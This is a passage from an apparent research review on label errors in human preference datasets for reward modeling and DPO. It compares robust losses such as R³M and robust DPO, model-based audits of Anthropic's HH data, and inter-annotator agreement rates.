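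In four of the nine stochastic settings, the best value of λ was 0.1, which is low enough for R³M to flag both possible labels on any close pair. At that setting, R³M gives all the labels on such pairs equal influence instead of picking out a few outliers, and this apparently helps when labels are noisy throughout. An improvement from R³M on real data is therefore not evidence that the errors in the data are rare. Bukharin and colleagues describe some of their noise as possibly not sparse and present this as a strength of the method.

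Myopic noise is deterministic. The labels are consistent with a different reward that counts recent steps more heavily, and every error favors the option that scores higher under that reward. R³M raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.69 to 0.79 at the strongest setting, but neither loss recovered the full reward.

Bukharin and colleagues also checked the labels that R³M had flagged with a positive perturbation factor. Under all three rules, these labels were wrong more often than the rest. For stochastic noise, they ran the check at a temperature of 1, so the "outliers" were labels that favored the worse option by ordinary chance.

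### Why errors on the clearest pairs do so much damage

On HalfCheetah and Ant, doubling the irrational rate from 12.5% to 25% turned a moderate loss into a near-total one. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the reward depends on a single feature, that true reward gaps follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that every label is correct before the flips. When training starts, all fitted gaps are zero and every label pulls equally hard on its own gap. The effect on the reward's one weight is then proportional to the size of the true gap, so clear pairs count for more. The net signal, as a share of what clean labels would give, is

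$$S=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,|g_i^*|}{\sum_i |g_i^*|}$$

where $g_i^*$ is the true gap and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a flipped one. If S is negative, the fitted reward prefers the worse response on every pair. The same share of flips gives very different results depending on where they fall:

| Share of labels flipped | On the clearest pairs | At random | On the closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
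| 6.25% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 12.5% | 38% | 75% | 98% |
| 25% | −3% | 50% | 90% |

The clearest quarter of the pairs carries slightly more than half of the total signal, so reversing those labels outweighs the correct labels on the other three quarters. R³M can't prevent this in the one-feature case. Its cap applies equally to every label at the start, which slows training without changing its direction, and because the loss is convex, the final fit keeps the same sign. A neural network has many parameters and real reward gaps needn't follow a bell curve, so the exact share of reversed labels at which the fit changes sign will differ. But the calculation agrees with the sharp drop on two of the robots and with how little R³M softened it.

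### Random flips in language data

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues randomly flipped labels at several rates in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and in a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Random flips at a fixed rate are another kind of noise that isn't sparse. They trained Llama-2 7B with ordinary DPO and with the R³M version, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses on 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. The R³M version scored higher at every flip rate they tried, and on summarization its lead was larger with added flips than without.

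Wang and colleagues, whose loss assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset, ran a broader comparison on dialogue and summarization data, with GPT-5 as the judge and 1,000 test prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B on the Anthropic dialogues, the win rates against the model before preference training were:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
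| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Ordinary DPO lost five points when a fifth of the labels were flipped, while the two methods that model the flips had no measurable loss. Label smoothing didn't help, which is what the theory would predict. With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points.

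These results depend on favorable tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately at each noise level, and the candidate rates for robust DPO were 10%, 20% and 40%, which include both rates they had added. Their own loss needs a less precise estimate of the flip rate. They suggest a default setting that corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 44%, well above the 20% added in one of the tests. Assuming a rate that high greatly exaggerates reward gaps, but the tests can't detect this kind of distortion because a win rate depends on which responses the model produces, not on whether its implied probabilities are accurate.

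The damage from flipped labels also varied with the base model. Wang and colleagues generated 20 responses to each prompt, selected the one the reward model scored highest and compared it with the language model's default response. On the dialogues, responses selected with ordinary reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B won 80.0% of these comparisons with no added flips and 69.7% at a 40% flip rate. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, so selecting with the reward model was apparently worse than using the default response. With Wang and colleagues' loss, the Qwen win rate at 40% flips was 58.2%.

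The differences were smaller when the reward model guided reinforcement learning. Qwen's win rate fell from 55.0% to 48.5% with the ordinary loss and from 60.3% to 56.5% with the corrected one. GPT-5, the judge, seems reasonably reliable for these comparisons. On 100 prompts with 40% of labels flipped, three human annotators gave DPO a win rate of 62.6% and Wang and colleagues' loss 67.6%. GPT-5 gave them 62.0% and 71.0%.

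### Flips aimed at pairs with similar rewards

If human errors gather on ambiguous pairs, random flips are the wrong test. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried instance-dependent noise on the dialogues. They scored every response with a standard reward model, normalized the scores and set each pair's flip probability in proportion to

$$\frac{\min(r_1,r_2)}{r_1+r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. They then rescaled the probabilities to average 20% or 40%. The same model, Qwen-3-1.7B, also appears in their tests with random flips, which allows a comparison at equal rates:

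| Method | 20%, random | 20%, similar rewards | 40%, random | 40%, similar rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 55.5% | 56.8% | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| Reward model, robust DPO's correction | 62.5% | 58.0% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| Reward model, Wang and colleagues' loss | 61.8% | 59.5% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| DPO | 68.2% | 68.7% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Robust DPO | 72.9% | 73.3% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
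| DPO, Wang and colleagues' loss | 81.2% | 77.9% | 73.0% | 68.0% |

The location of the flips made no clear difference to the two ordinary methods. With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected methods did 3.6 to 5 points worse when the flips were aimed at pairs with similar rewards. They still beat the ordinary methods, but part of their advantage came from the noise being of a kind that suited them.

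The one-feature calculation predicts that errors on close pairs should be much less harmful than random ones. The ordinary methods showed no such benefit, possibly because the rule concentrates errors only weakly. Before rescaling, no pair's flip probability can exceed one half. For the average to reach 40%, at least 80% of the pairs must have some chance of being flipped, including many clear ones. Rescaling could lift the limit, but then most labels on the closest pairs would be wrong. The flip probability also depends on more than the gap between the two scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.9 give a probability of 0.47 before rescaling, while scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.33.

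The measure of success may also matter. The calculation concerns the overall direction of the reward, but choosing the best of 20 responses requires fine distinctions between good ones, which a reward model learns from labels on close pairs.

### Close pairs and error filters

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made a similar comparison in a robotics study, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, but concentrated the errors more strongly on certain pairs. They corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in six simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. One of their rules flips the labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps under the current reward model. Another makes flips more likely when the two stretches of behavior are physically similar.

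They tested four learning methods. RIME looks for wrong labels by measuring how far each label departs from the reward model's prediction. It trusts those that are close and reverses some that are far off. The other three, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, don't check for errors. The average returns in the paper allow a count of how often each targeted rule did more damage than random flips at the same rate, out of 24 combinations of task and rate:

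| Method | Small-gap flips worse than random | Similar-behavior flips worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| PEBBLE | 11 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| RUNE | 13 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| SURF | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The methods without a filter did worse with small-gap flips than with random flips about half the time, and worse with similar-behavior flips about a third of the time. RIME usually did worse with either kind than with random flips. On HalfCheetah at a 30% flip rate, RIME's average return was 473 with random flips and 182 with small-gap flips. At 40%, the averages were 309 and 2.

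RIME's way of detecting errors explains the pattern. Its filter catches wrong labels that strongly contradict the reward model, but wrong labels on close pairs contradict it only slightly. R³M and trimmed likelihood probably have the same weakness, although Li and colleagues didn't test either method.

The counts are crude because five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. PEBBLE's return on HalfCheetah with 20% small-gap flips was 488, with a standard deviation of 238. The small-gap rule is also harsher than ordinary mistakes on ambiguous pairs, because it reverses every label it selects, whereas a labeler who can't tell two options apart would still be right half the time. And it selects pairs by the learned gap instead of the true one. Early in training, the reward model can give similar scores to two options when one is clearly better, so some of the flips land on clear pairs.

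Li and colleagues also tried removing the comparisons most likely to be wrong. On one task with similar-behavior flips, they gave the algorithm the error rate and trained it only on the least similar pairs, keeping a share equal to the share of correct labels. This consistently beat RIME alone. The method requires knowing how many errors there are and where they occur, which a developer with real data doesn't know.

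None of these studies compares random errors, errors on close pairs and errors on clear pairs at the same error rate. Bukharin and colleagues flip clear pairs at known rates, but their other two rules for adding errors don't set a rate. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare random flips with flips on close pairs, but neither group targets the pairs with the largest reward gaps. The claim that errors on clear pairs are the most harmful is therefore supported by calculation and by the collapse in the robots' performance in the R³M experiments, but it has not been tested by direct comparison.

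### Labels that are wrong by degree

Some datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers one response over another, so a label can misstate the strength of a preference without favoring the wrong response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, which has seven levels, from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Its model learns cutoffs that divide the reward gap between two responses into these levels.

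They corrupted the labels in two ways. "Systematic" noise moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. Random noise replaces it with any of the seven levels. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.843 with no added noise. With noise it was:

| Labels corrupted | Preferences reversed by random noise | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, one-level shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
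| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The second column follows from the rule used to corrupt the labels. Three of the seven levels favor the other response, so replacing a label reverses its preference three times in seven. A one-level shift can turn a weak preference into a tie but never reverses it, which is why shifting every label, a corruption rate of 100%, did no harm. A corruption rate means little unless the rule is also known, since a rate of only 25% did severe harm on the robots.

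The comparison is weaker evidence about systematic error than its name suggests, because the shifts go up as often as down. They therefore have no consistent direction, unlike errors caused by a shared preference for longer answers. Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% random noise matched the clean baseline. It did on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654), but on RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.04. That drop may be partly due to chance, since the results for one-level shifts vary by almost as much with no clear trend.

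### Errors that the experimenter didn't place

In one experiment, Li and colleagues let an imperfect labeler determine where the errors fell. They asked three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that reads images and text, which of two images came closer to achieving a task's goal. They then compared training on those labels with training on labels that had the same error rate but randomly placed errors. In CartPole, where the goal is to balance a pole on a cart, the returns were (higher is better):

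| Labeler | Error rate | Return, model's own errors | Return, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, but its labels were far more useful than randomly corrupted ones. Most of its errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so its labels on the clearer pairs were mostly correct. The one-feature calculation predicts this benefit when errors fall on close pairs.

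The evidence is thin, however. Random errors did less harm than the model's own errors with the two larger models, but Li and colleagues trained with each of those models only once. In a second task, in which a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal, the labelers were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs, and no policy solved the task with either kind of error. Many of these mistakes were again on similar images, but the labeler also mislabeled a pair in which one image showed the ball already in the goal.

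## Estimates of label error in public datasets made by models

Checking every preference label by hand would cost too much, so several research groups have used a model to pick out the suspicious ones. They have audited HH, Anthropic's dialogue dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, more than any other dataset. Their estimates of its label error rate range from 1.2% to 39%.

The lowest estimate is a by-product of training R³M on HH. Bukharin and colleagues added no errors to the labels, and the method gave 1.2% of them a positive perturbation factor. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH and found that the average reward gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the same share from its own model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which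 introduced SelectiveRM, reports that Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabeled data, flagged 38.97%. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge randomly drawn labels, and it rejected 14.9% of those from the training data and 18.4% from the test data.

| Audit of HH | What makes a label suspect | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
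| Bukharin and colleagues | R³M gives it a positive perturbation factor | 1.2% |
| Song and colleagues, training labels | Gemini 3.1 Pro calls it clearly wrong | 14.9% |
| Song and colleagues, test labels | Gemini 3.1 Pro calls it clearly wrong | 18.4% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Ten reward models give it a negative average gap | About 25% |
| *RLTHF* | A model prefers the rejected response | 25% |
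| Song and colleagues, test labels | A smaller language model picks the other response | About 37% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Cleanlab flags it | 38.97% |

### The same labels under different cutoffs

R³M and the ten-model audit both measure how strongly a label contradicts a reward model, but they use different thresholds. The ten-model audit counts any label with a negative gap, meaning that the models give it a probability below 50%. R³M flags a label only if its fitted probability is below 1 − λ. For dialogue, Bukharin and colleagues tried λ at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, so the cutoff was 25%, 20% or 15%.

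The cutoff alone can account for much of the difference. Suppose that the true reward gaps in a dataset follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.7, and that every label is an ordinary Bradley–Terry draw. Suppose also that the auditing model knows the true rewards exactly. No label is corrupted, yet the audit would report:

| Cutoff for a suspect label | Share of labels below it |
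|---|---|
| 50% (any negative gap) | 25% |
| 35% (R³M, λ = 0.65) | 13% |
| 25% (R³M, λ = 0.75) | 7% |
| 15% (R³M, λ = 0.85) | 2.5% |

So a clean dataset with many close pairs can produce the 25% that the ten-model audit found. Too many contradictions on clear pairs would be better evidence of corruption. If the rewards are right and no label is corrupted, labels with a gap of −g should be $e^{-g}$ times as common as labels with a gap of g, so a gap of −3 should be about 5% as common as a gap of 3. None of these audits includes that comparison, which would require a reward model whose probabilities are accurate on labels it hasn't trained on.

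The share of labels that R³M flags also depends on DPO's tuning parameter β, which scales the implicit reward gap. Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 for dialogue. The difference in log-ratios needed to flag a label is 30 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.3.

R³M flagged 10.8% of labels in the Reddit summaries, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that this dataset may be noisier than HH. The comparison is shaky because they also tried λ = 0.65 for the summaries, which makes labels easier to flag. *RLTHF* reports the opposite order, with negative preferences on 20% of the summarization labels and 25% of the HH labels.

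Bukharin and colleagues have some evidence that R³M's flags are informative. Claude 3 agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the rest. They also cite their results from training on unmodified HH, where R³M won 64.1% of comparisons with the starting model and ordinary DPO won 59.9%. But R³M also helps when noise is common, so the higher win rate doesn't support the 1.2% figure. And the check with Claude doesn't measure how many wrong labels R³M left unflagged.

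A model will also miss some errors in the labels it was trained on, because training raises the gap of every recorded label, right or wrong. The ten reward models made only one pass through the data. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained for longer, accuracy on the training labels kept rising while accuracy on held-out labels did not. More training would therefore have turned some negative gaps positive and lowered the 25% figure without any change in the labels.

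Judges from outside the dataset avoid this problem. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares several cleaning methods, including one that uses GPT-4o and another that uses a committee of six public reward models. A third method ranks the labels by reward gap and treats a preset share, between 10% and 40%, as wrong, so it does not estimate the error rate.

### Pairs turned into single labels

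The Cleanlab audit covered five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* presents these figures as noise rates that range from minor to nearly half the data. The jump between the third and fourth rows probably has more to do with the form of the labels than with noise. SelectiveRM needs a label for each response. The first three datasets have ratings of single responses, for severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness in HelpSteer and overall quality in UltraFeedback, and the paper splits each scale into high and low. HH and SHP instead record choices between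 two responses.

The paper doesn't explain how those choices were converted. Its 321,600 HH samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that each chosen response became a "good" sample and each rejected one a "bad" sample. If so, the conversion creates apparent errors, because a chosen response was only preferred to the other response in its pair and may be worse than a response rejected in a stronger pair.

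A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same quality distribution, and annotators always choose the better one. A response better than a fraction u of all responses then wins with probability u. A classifier given u for one response at a time is most accurate when it labels the upper half good and the rest bad. Its predictions will still disagree with 25% of the labels, even though every pair is labeled correctly.

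Cleanlab doesn't flag every such disagreement. Under its basic rule, a sample labeled "bad" is suspect if the classifier's probability of "good" exceeds the average it gives to samples labeled "good", and the same test applies in reverse to samples labeled "good". In this example the threshold is two-thirds, and the rule flags one sample in nine. If the classifier can't predict which responses won, its probabilities and the threshold are all close to one half, and the rule flags about half of the samples. So even if every pair label is correct, the rule can flag between 11% and about 50% of samples. The figures for HH and SHP fall in that range, so they provide almost no information about annotators' mistakes.

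The low figures don't measure errors in preference labels either. The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF apparently concerns ratings of harm severity, and a low figure means a classifier can predict those ratings well. Ratings with a consistent bias are also predictable, so Cleanlab would tend not to flag them.

### Apparent reversals and near-ties

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also looked at where the suspect labels are. They set aside a tenth of about 170,000 HH comparisons and trained ten models based on Llama 2 7B on the rest, using the same labels in a different order each time. They call the average reward gap across the ten models a label's preference strength.

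In one comparison, with a strength of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the annotator chose a refusal over a response that supplies an address. In another, with a strength of 0.003, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. It's hard to see what a wrong label would mean for that pair. The lowest strength among the printed examples is −5.86, for a comparison about how to study for a test.

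To check these scores, they had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs, then sorted the pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of pairs in the highest-strength group, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest-strength group. The annotators' choices therefore barely predicted GPT-4's near zero. In the lowest group, GPT-4's choices matched those of the ten models rather than the annotators' on about 418 pairs.

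Those 500 pairs are only about 3% of the held-out data, so the 16.4% doesn't describe all the labels with a negative gap. Most of those labels have gaps closer to zero, where GPT-4 would presumably agree with the annotators more often. But the 418 labels alone make up about 2.5% of the held-out data, twice the share of HH labels that R³M flagged.

In a second test, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. They measured accuracy on the held-out pairs:

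| Part of the training data, by strength | Accuracy after training on it alone |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Worse than guessing |
| Next fifth | About 50% |
| Remaining three-fifths | Clearly better than guessing |

Flipping the labels in each of the two lowest tenths and retraining on that tenth raised accuracy. The paper concludes that the lowest fifth is mostly incorrect labels and the next fifth mostly ambiguous ones. If so, about 20% of HH labels favor the worse response, and another 20% are for pairs of responses that barely differ.

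The training results are weaker evidence of mistakes than they seem, because the models' own rewards determine which labels go into the lowest group. In the uncorrupted dataset described earlier, 25% of labels also favor the response with the lower true reward. A reward model trained on those labels alone would do worse than guessing, and flipping the labels would fix the problem. The same would happen if the labels were the honest choices of a minority. The experiment shows only that the lowest fifth conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.

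Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained on the full dataset with the suspect labels flipped. The ordinary reward model was more accurate on the original held-out labels, while the one trained on flipped labels was steadier and did better overall on GPT-4's labels. They attribute the ordinary model's advantage to overfitting, but both results could also mean that flipping moved the reward model away from the annotators' preferences and toward GPT-4's. The model trained on flipped labels was also steadier on a third test set, made up of pairs on which the annotators and GPT-4 agreed. This gives their explanation some support, because those labels don't favor either side.

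Sorting by strength can't show whether errors are concentrated on ambiguous pairs. Like trimming, it usually misses wrong labels on those pairs, because they end up among the near-ties. *RLTHF* describes a related problem in which human mistakes mix with hard-to-annotate pairs when a model sorts the data by reward.

A pair with a large gap isn't necessarily clear to people, either. Training on only the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did not give the best reward model. The training loss fell quickly toward zero, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the model had learned surface patterns. A label that contradicts such a pattern can have a very negative gap and still be right.

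### Stronger judges on the same data

Song and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B read each comparison and assign a probability to the response that the annotator had chosen. The model then did this 15 more times, each time after seeing one of the 15 most similar comparisons with its label. They flagged the 8,500 labels (5.3%) whose probability changed most unusually, in either direction, compared with the labels on similar comparisons.

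In the second stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro read each flagged comparison alongside the neighbor that had lowered its probability most, and judged whether either label was wrong. Its instructions were to mark only labels that should strictly be flipped and to leave out toss-ups. It rejected 32.4% of the flagged labels and, under the same procedure, 14.9% of 1,490 randomly drawn labels.

Some of the errors it found are in pairs where one response is clearly better. In one, a user who has had a few drinks says they think they're fine to drive. One response suggests trying to drive as a test, and the other advises against driving and offers to call a ride. The annotator chose the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that label would rarely occur by chance if most people share the judge's view of the pair.

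The search found 3,873 wrong labels, or 2.4% of the training data, but the random sample implies a total of about 24,000. Gemini rejected 11.2% of even the labels that the first stage found least unusual. By this standard, wrong labels therefore occur throughout the dataset, and most of them aren't unusual enough for the first stage to flag.

That is a problem for methods that rely on wrong labels being easy to tell from correct ones. Song and colleagues also ranked labels by their DPO loss partway through training, which is close to the signal that R³M uses. A confirmed error had a higher loss than another label about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ranking helps find errors, but the labels it flagged would include many correct ones.

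A newer model also disagrees with HH labels about as often as the ten older ones did. After nearly one pass of DPO training on all the labels, Qwen3.5-9B still preferred the rejected response on 29% of a control sample that Song and colleagues treated as clean, and on 59% of the confirmed errors.

The estimate varies with the sample and the judge. In a smaller random sample of about 350 training labels, Gemini rejected 19.7%. On the test data, Song and colleagues had two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick, repeat the judgments on the flagged pairs. Any two of the three judges agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs, and they differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. If randomly drawn test labels followed the same pattern, the 18.4% would fall to about 11% if at least two judges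 had to agree and to less than 4% if all three did.

These results narrow the range for HH somewhat. Cleanlab's 39% doesn't measure errors in pair labels, and R³M's 1.2% looks too low as the share of labels that favor a clearly worse response. The estimates in between run from about 4% to about 20%, depending mostly on how sure a judge has to be before a label counts as wrong. None of the audits used questions with verified answers, which would remove the effect of the judge's taste.

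Even a perfect judge would count some uncorrupted labels as errors. If it judged the uncorrupted dataset and ignored every pair with a gap below 0.5, where fewer than 62% of people would choose the better response, it would still count 14.5% of all labels as wrong. That is almost exactly Gemini's figure for the training data. A judge that ignored more pairs would count fewer errors, and it is unknown how strictly Gemini applied the rule about toss-ups.

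### Mistakes that annotators and auditors share

A model used to audit labels can miss errors that it would also make. In the earlier example, annotators pick the longer response one time in five. On close pairs where that response is worse, a reward model trained on their labels will still give it a slightly higher score. An audit based on negative gaps then flags the 48% of labels that correctly favor the shorter response and passes the wrong ones. Flipping the flagged labels would make every label on these pairs favor the worse response.

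The same audit works on clear pairs, because most labels there favor the better response despite the bias, so the labels that length decided stand out. Averaging ten reward models makes no difference in either case if all ten learned from the same labels. Averaging smooths out differences between training runs, but a bias in the data affects every run.

A judge from outside the dataset helps detect label errors to the extent that its biases differ from the annotators'. Song and colleagues note that language models used as judges often favor particular lengths or formats, which may also be true of annotators. In their audit of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, they found answers with fabricated citations that had received the top score. They suggest that raters reward fluent, well-formatted answers even when the content is made up. A judge that can't look up citations could make the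 same mistake.

A judge's own preferences can also inflate the error count. The instructions for the HH audit put harmlessness above helpfulness, so the audit could record an annotator's choice of the more useful answer to a borderline request as objectively wrong, even if the annotator only had different priorities.

Agreement among models is limited evidence that a label is wrong. On the 191 test labels that Gemini rejected, three smaller language models also disagreed with the annotators 73% to 83% of the time, compared with about 37% on the whole test set. On labels that all three judges considered wrong, the smaller models disagreed with the annotators 87% to 95% of the time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement may partly reflect preferences that language models share, rather than independent confirmation.

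The estimate depends heavily on how much the judge's mistakes overlap with the annotators'. Suppose the annotators and the judge each choose the wrong response on 10% of pairs. If they make their mistakes on the same pairs, the audit finds no errors. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of pairs, and if their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 20%. The annotators' error rate is 10% in each case, and the audit alone can't show which case applies.

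## Repeated human judgments of the same pair

A model used as an auditor may share the annotators' mistakes or have biases of its own. Asking several people to judge the same pair shows directly how much they disagree. Developers usually summarize this as an agreement rate, the share of cases in which two people choose the same response, which would be 50% if they chose at random. OpenAI reported 72.6% among the contractors who labeled comparisons for InstructGPT, and Anthropic reported about 63% between its own researchers and its crowd workers.

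### What one agreement rate leaves open

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator independently misses it with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

This equals 72.6% when e is about 16%. If annotators instead toss a coin on a share h of pairs and never err on the rest, agreement is 1 − h/2, which equals 72.6% when h is about 55%. Errors fall evenly across clear pairs in the first case, while in the second all the disagreement is on ambiguous pairs and involves no mistakes if those pairs are true ties.

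Uncorrupted Bradley–Terry labels can produce the same 72.6% agreement rate between two annotators. This happens if the true reward gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.3.

Collecting four votes per pair helps to tell these cases apart:

| Source of disagreement | Unanimous | Three against one | Two against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% error rate on every pair | 49% | 40% | 11% |
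| Bradley–Terry draws, no corruption | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| Coin tosses on 55% of pairs | 52% | 27% | 21% |

A few hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish 11% from 21%, but no number of pairs would be enough with only three votes on each. Three votes on two options are either unanimous or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three pairings of annotators disagree. The share of split pairs is therefore always 1.5 times the disagreement rate, or 41% here, whatever causes the disagreement.

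Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is consistent with even more explanations because it compares two different groups, researchers and crowd workers. If the two groups are equally error-prone, each is wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers are always right, the crowd workers are wrong 37% of the time. If all the disagreement comes from random choices, people choose at random on 74% of pairs.

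### Votes in real datasets

MultiPref has four votes on each of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank*, two came from crowd workers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too on only 27.6% of pairs. At OpenAI's agreement rate, that share would be 53% in the equal-error case and 59% in the coin-toss case. MultiPref's annotators evidently agreed less often, partly because its five-point scale lets them choose a tie.

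Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between that person's scores for the two responses. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everybody called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

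The 39% figure is not evidence for any one row of the table over the others. In all three cases, we would expect at least one dissenter among four forced votes on about half of pairs, and the definition used for the 39% leaves out many mild disagreements.

On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Random guessing doesn't explain this well, because an annotator who can't tell two responses apart has little reason to call one significantly better. Either at least one annotator made a serious mistake or the annotators wanted different things.

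Filtering can remove disagreement before anyone measures it. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 excludes samples with high disagreement, and they restored these samples for their study. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts MultiPref's votes into a share for each response, counting a tie as half a vote for each, and discards pairs that split evenly. Such filtering is reasonable for training data, but an agreement rate calculated afterward would be too high.

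*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, is a newer dataset that gives the full vote distribution, though with three annotators and four possible verdicts. All three annotators agreed on 39.2% of samples, two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. The paper calls this high consistency because random guessing would produce unanimity only 6.25% of the time, but beating chance is weak evidence of consistency. Two randomly chosen annotators agreed about 57% of the time.

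With four possible verdicts, three votes per sample give some information about the cause of disagreement. If annotators had guessed among all four verdicts on some samples and agreed on the rest, a 57% agreement rate would imply that all three votes differed on about 22% of samples. If every sample had the same chance of error, the figure would be about 11%. The observed figure is 8.3%, lower than both, so annotators seem to have been torn between two particular verdicts more often than they guessed. This rules out pure guessing among all four verdicts, but annotators may still have chosen at random between two, such as one response and a tie.

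### Ties and outright reversals

Forced choices exaggerate disagreement. If one person thinks two responses are equally good and another slightly prefers the second, binary labels can record them as preferring different responses. Studies that allow ties can separate such cases from reversals, in which two people actually prefer different responses.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that reversals are rare. Two groups judged the same 209 pairs of responses. One was highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other was outside annotators from the general public. The prompts included general knowledge, logical reasoning, tables and mathematics. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the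 other called a tie.

If every reversal came from a mistake, and the two groups made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each group would have picked the wrong winner on about 2.3% of items. That rate is much closer to the 1.2% of HH labels that R³M flagged than to the higher estimates from model-based audits. It is also low enough for a method that assumes errors on clear pairs are rare.

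Forcing the groups to choose a winner in every pair would have hidden this. If each group had tossed a coin whenever it saw a tie, they would have disagreed on at least 17% of items instead of 4.5%. All the extra disagreement would have come from pairs that at least one group considered equal.

Reversals were more common in a similar study of HH. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate course compare 720 pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Two students judged each pair, with the option of choosing neither response.

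| Study | Pairs | Same verdict | One tie, one winner | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 209 | 70% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 | 59% | 22% | 19% |

The difference in reversals is too large to be chance. By the same calculation, 19% corresponds to an error rate of about 11% per annotator. But Dsouza and Kovatchev kept their instructions generic and didn't define quality because they wanted a range of interpretations. Half of their prompts also came from the harmlessness data, where one student may value caution and another a direct answer. Yan and colleagues used trained staff in one group, and many of their prompts had answers that people could check. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

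*TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, is a third study that allowed ties. It reports relatively high agreement between human annotators, nearly 80% on 300 prompts.

### Why annotators disagree

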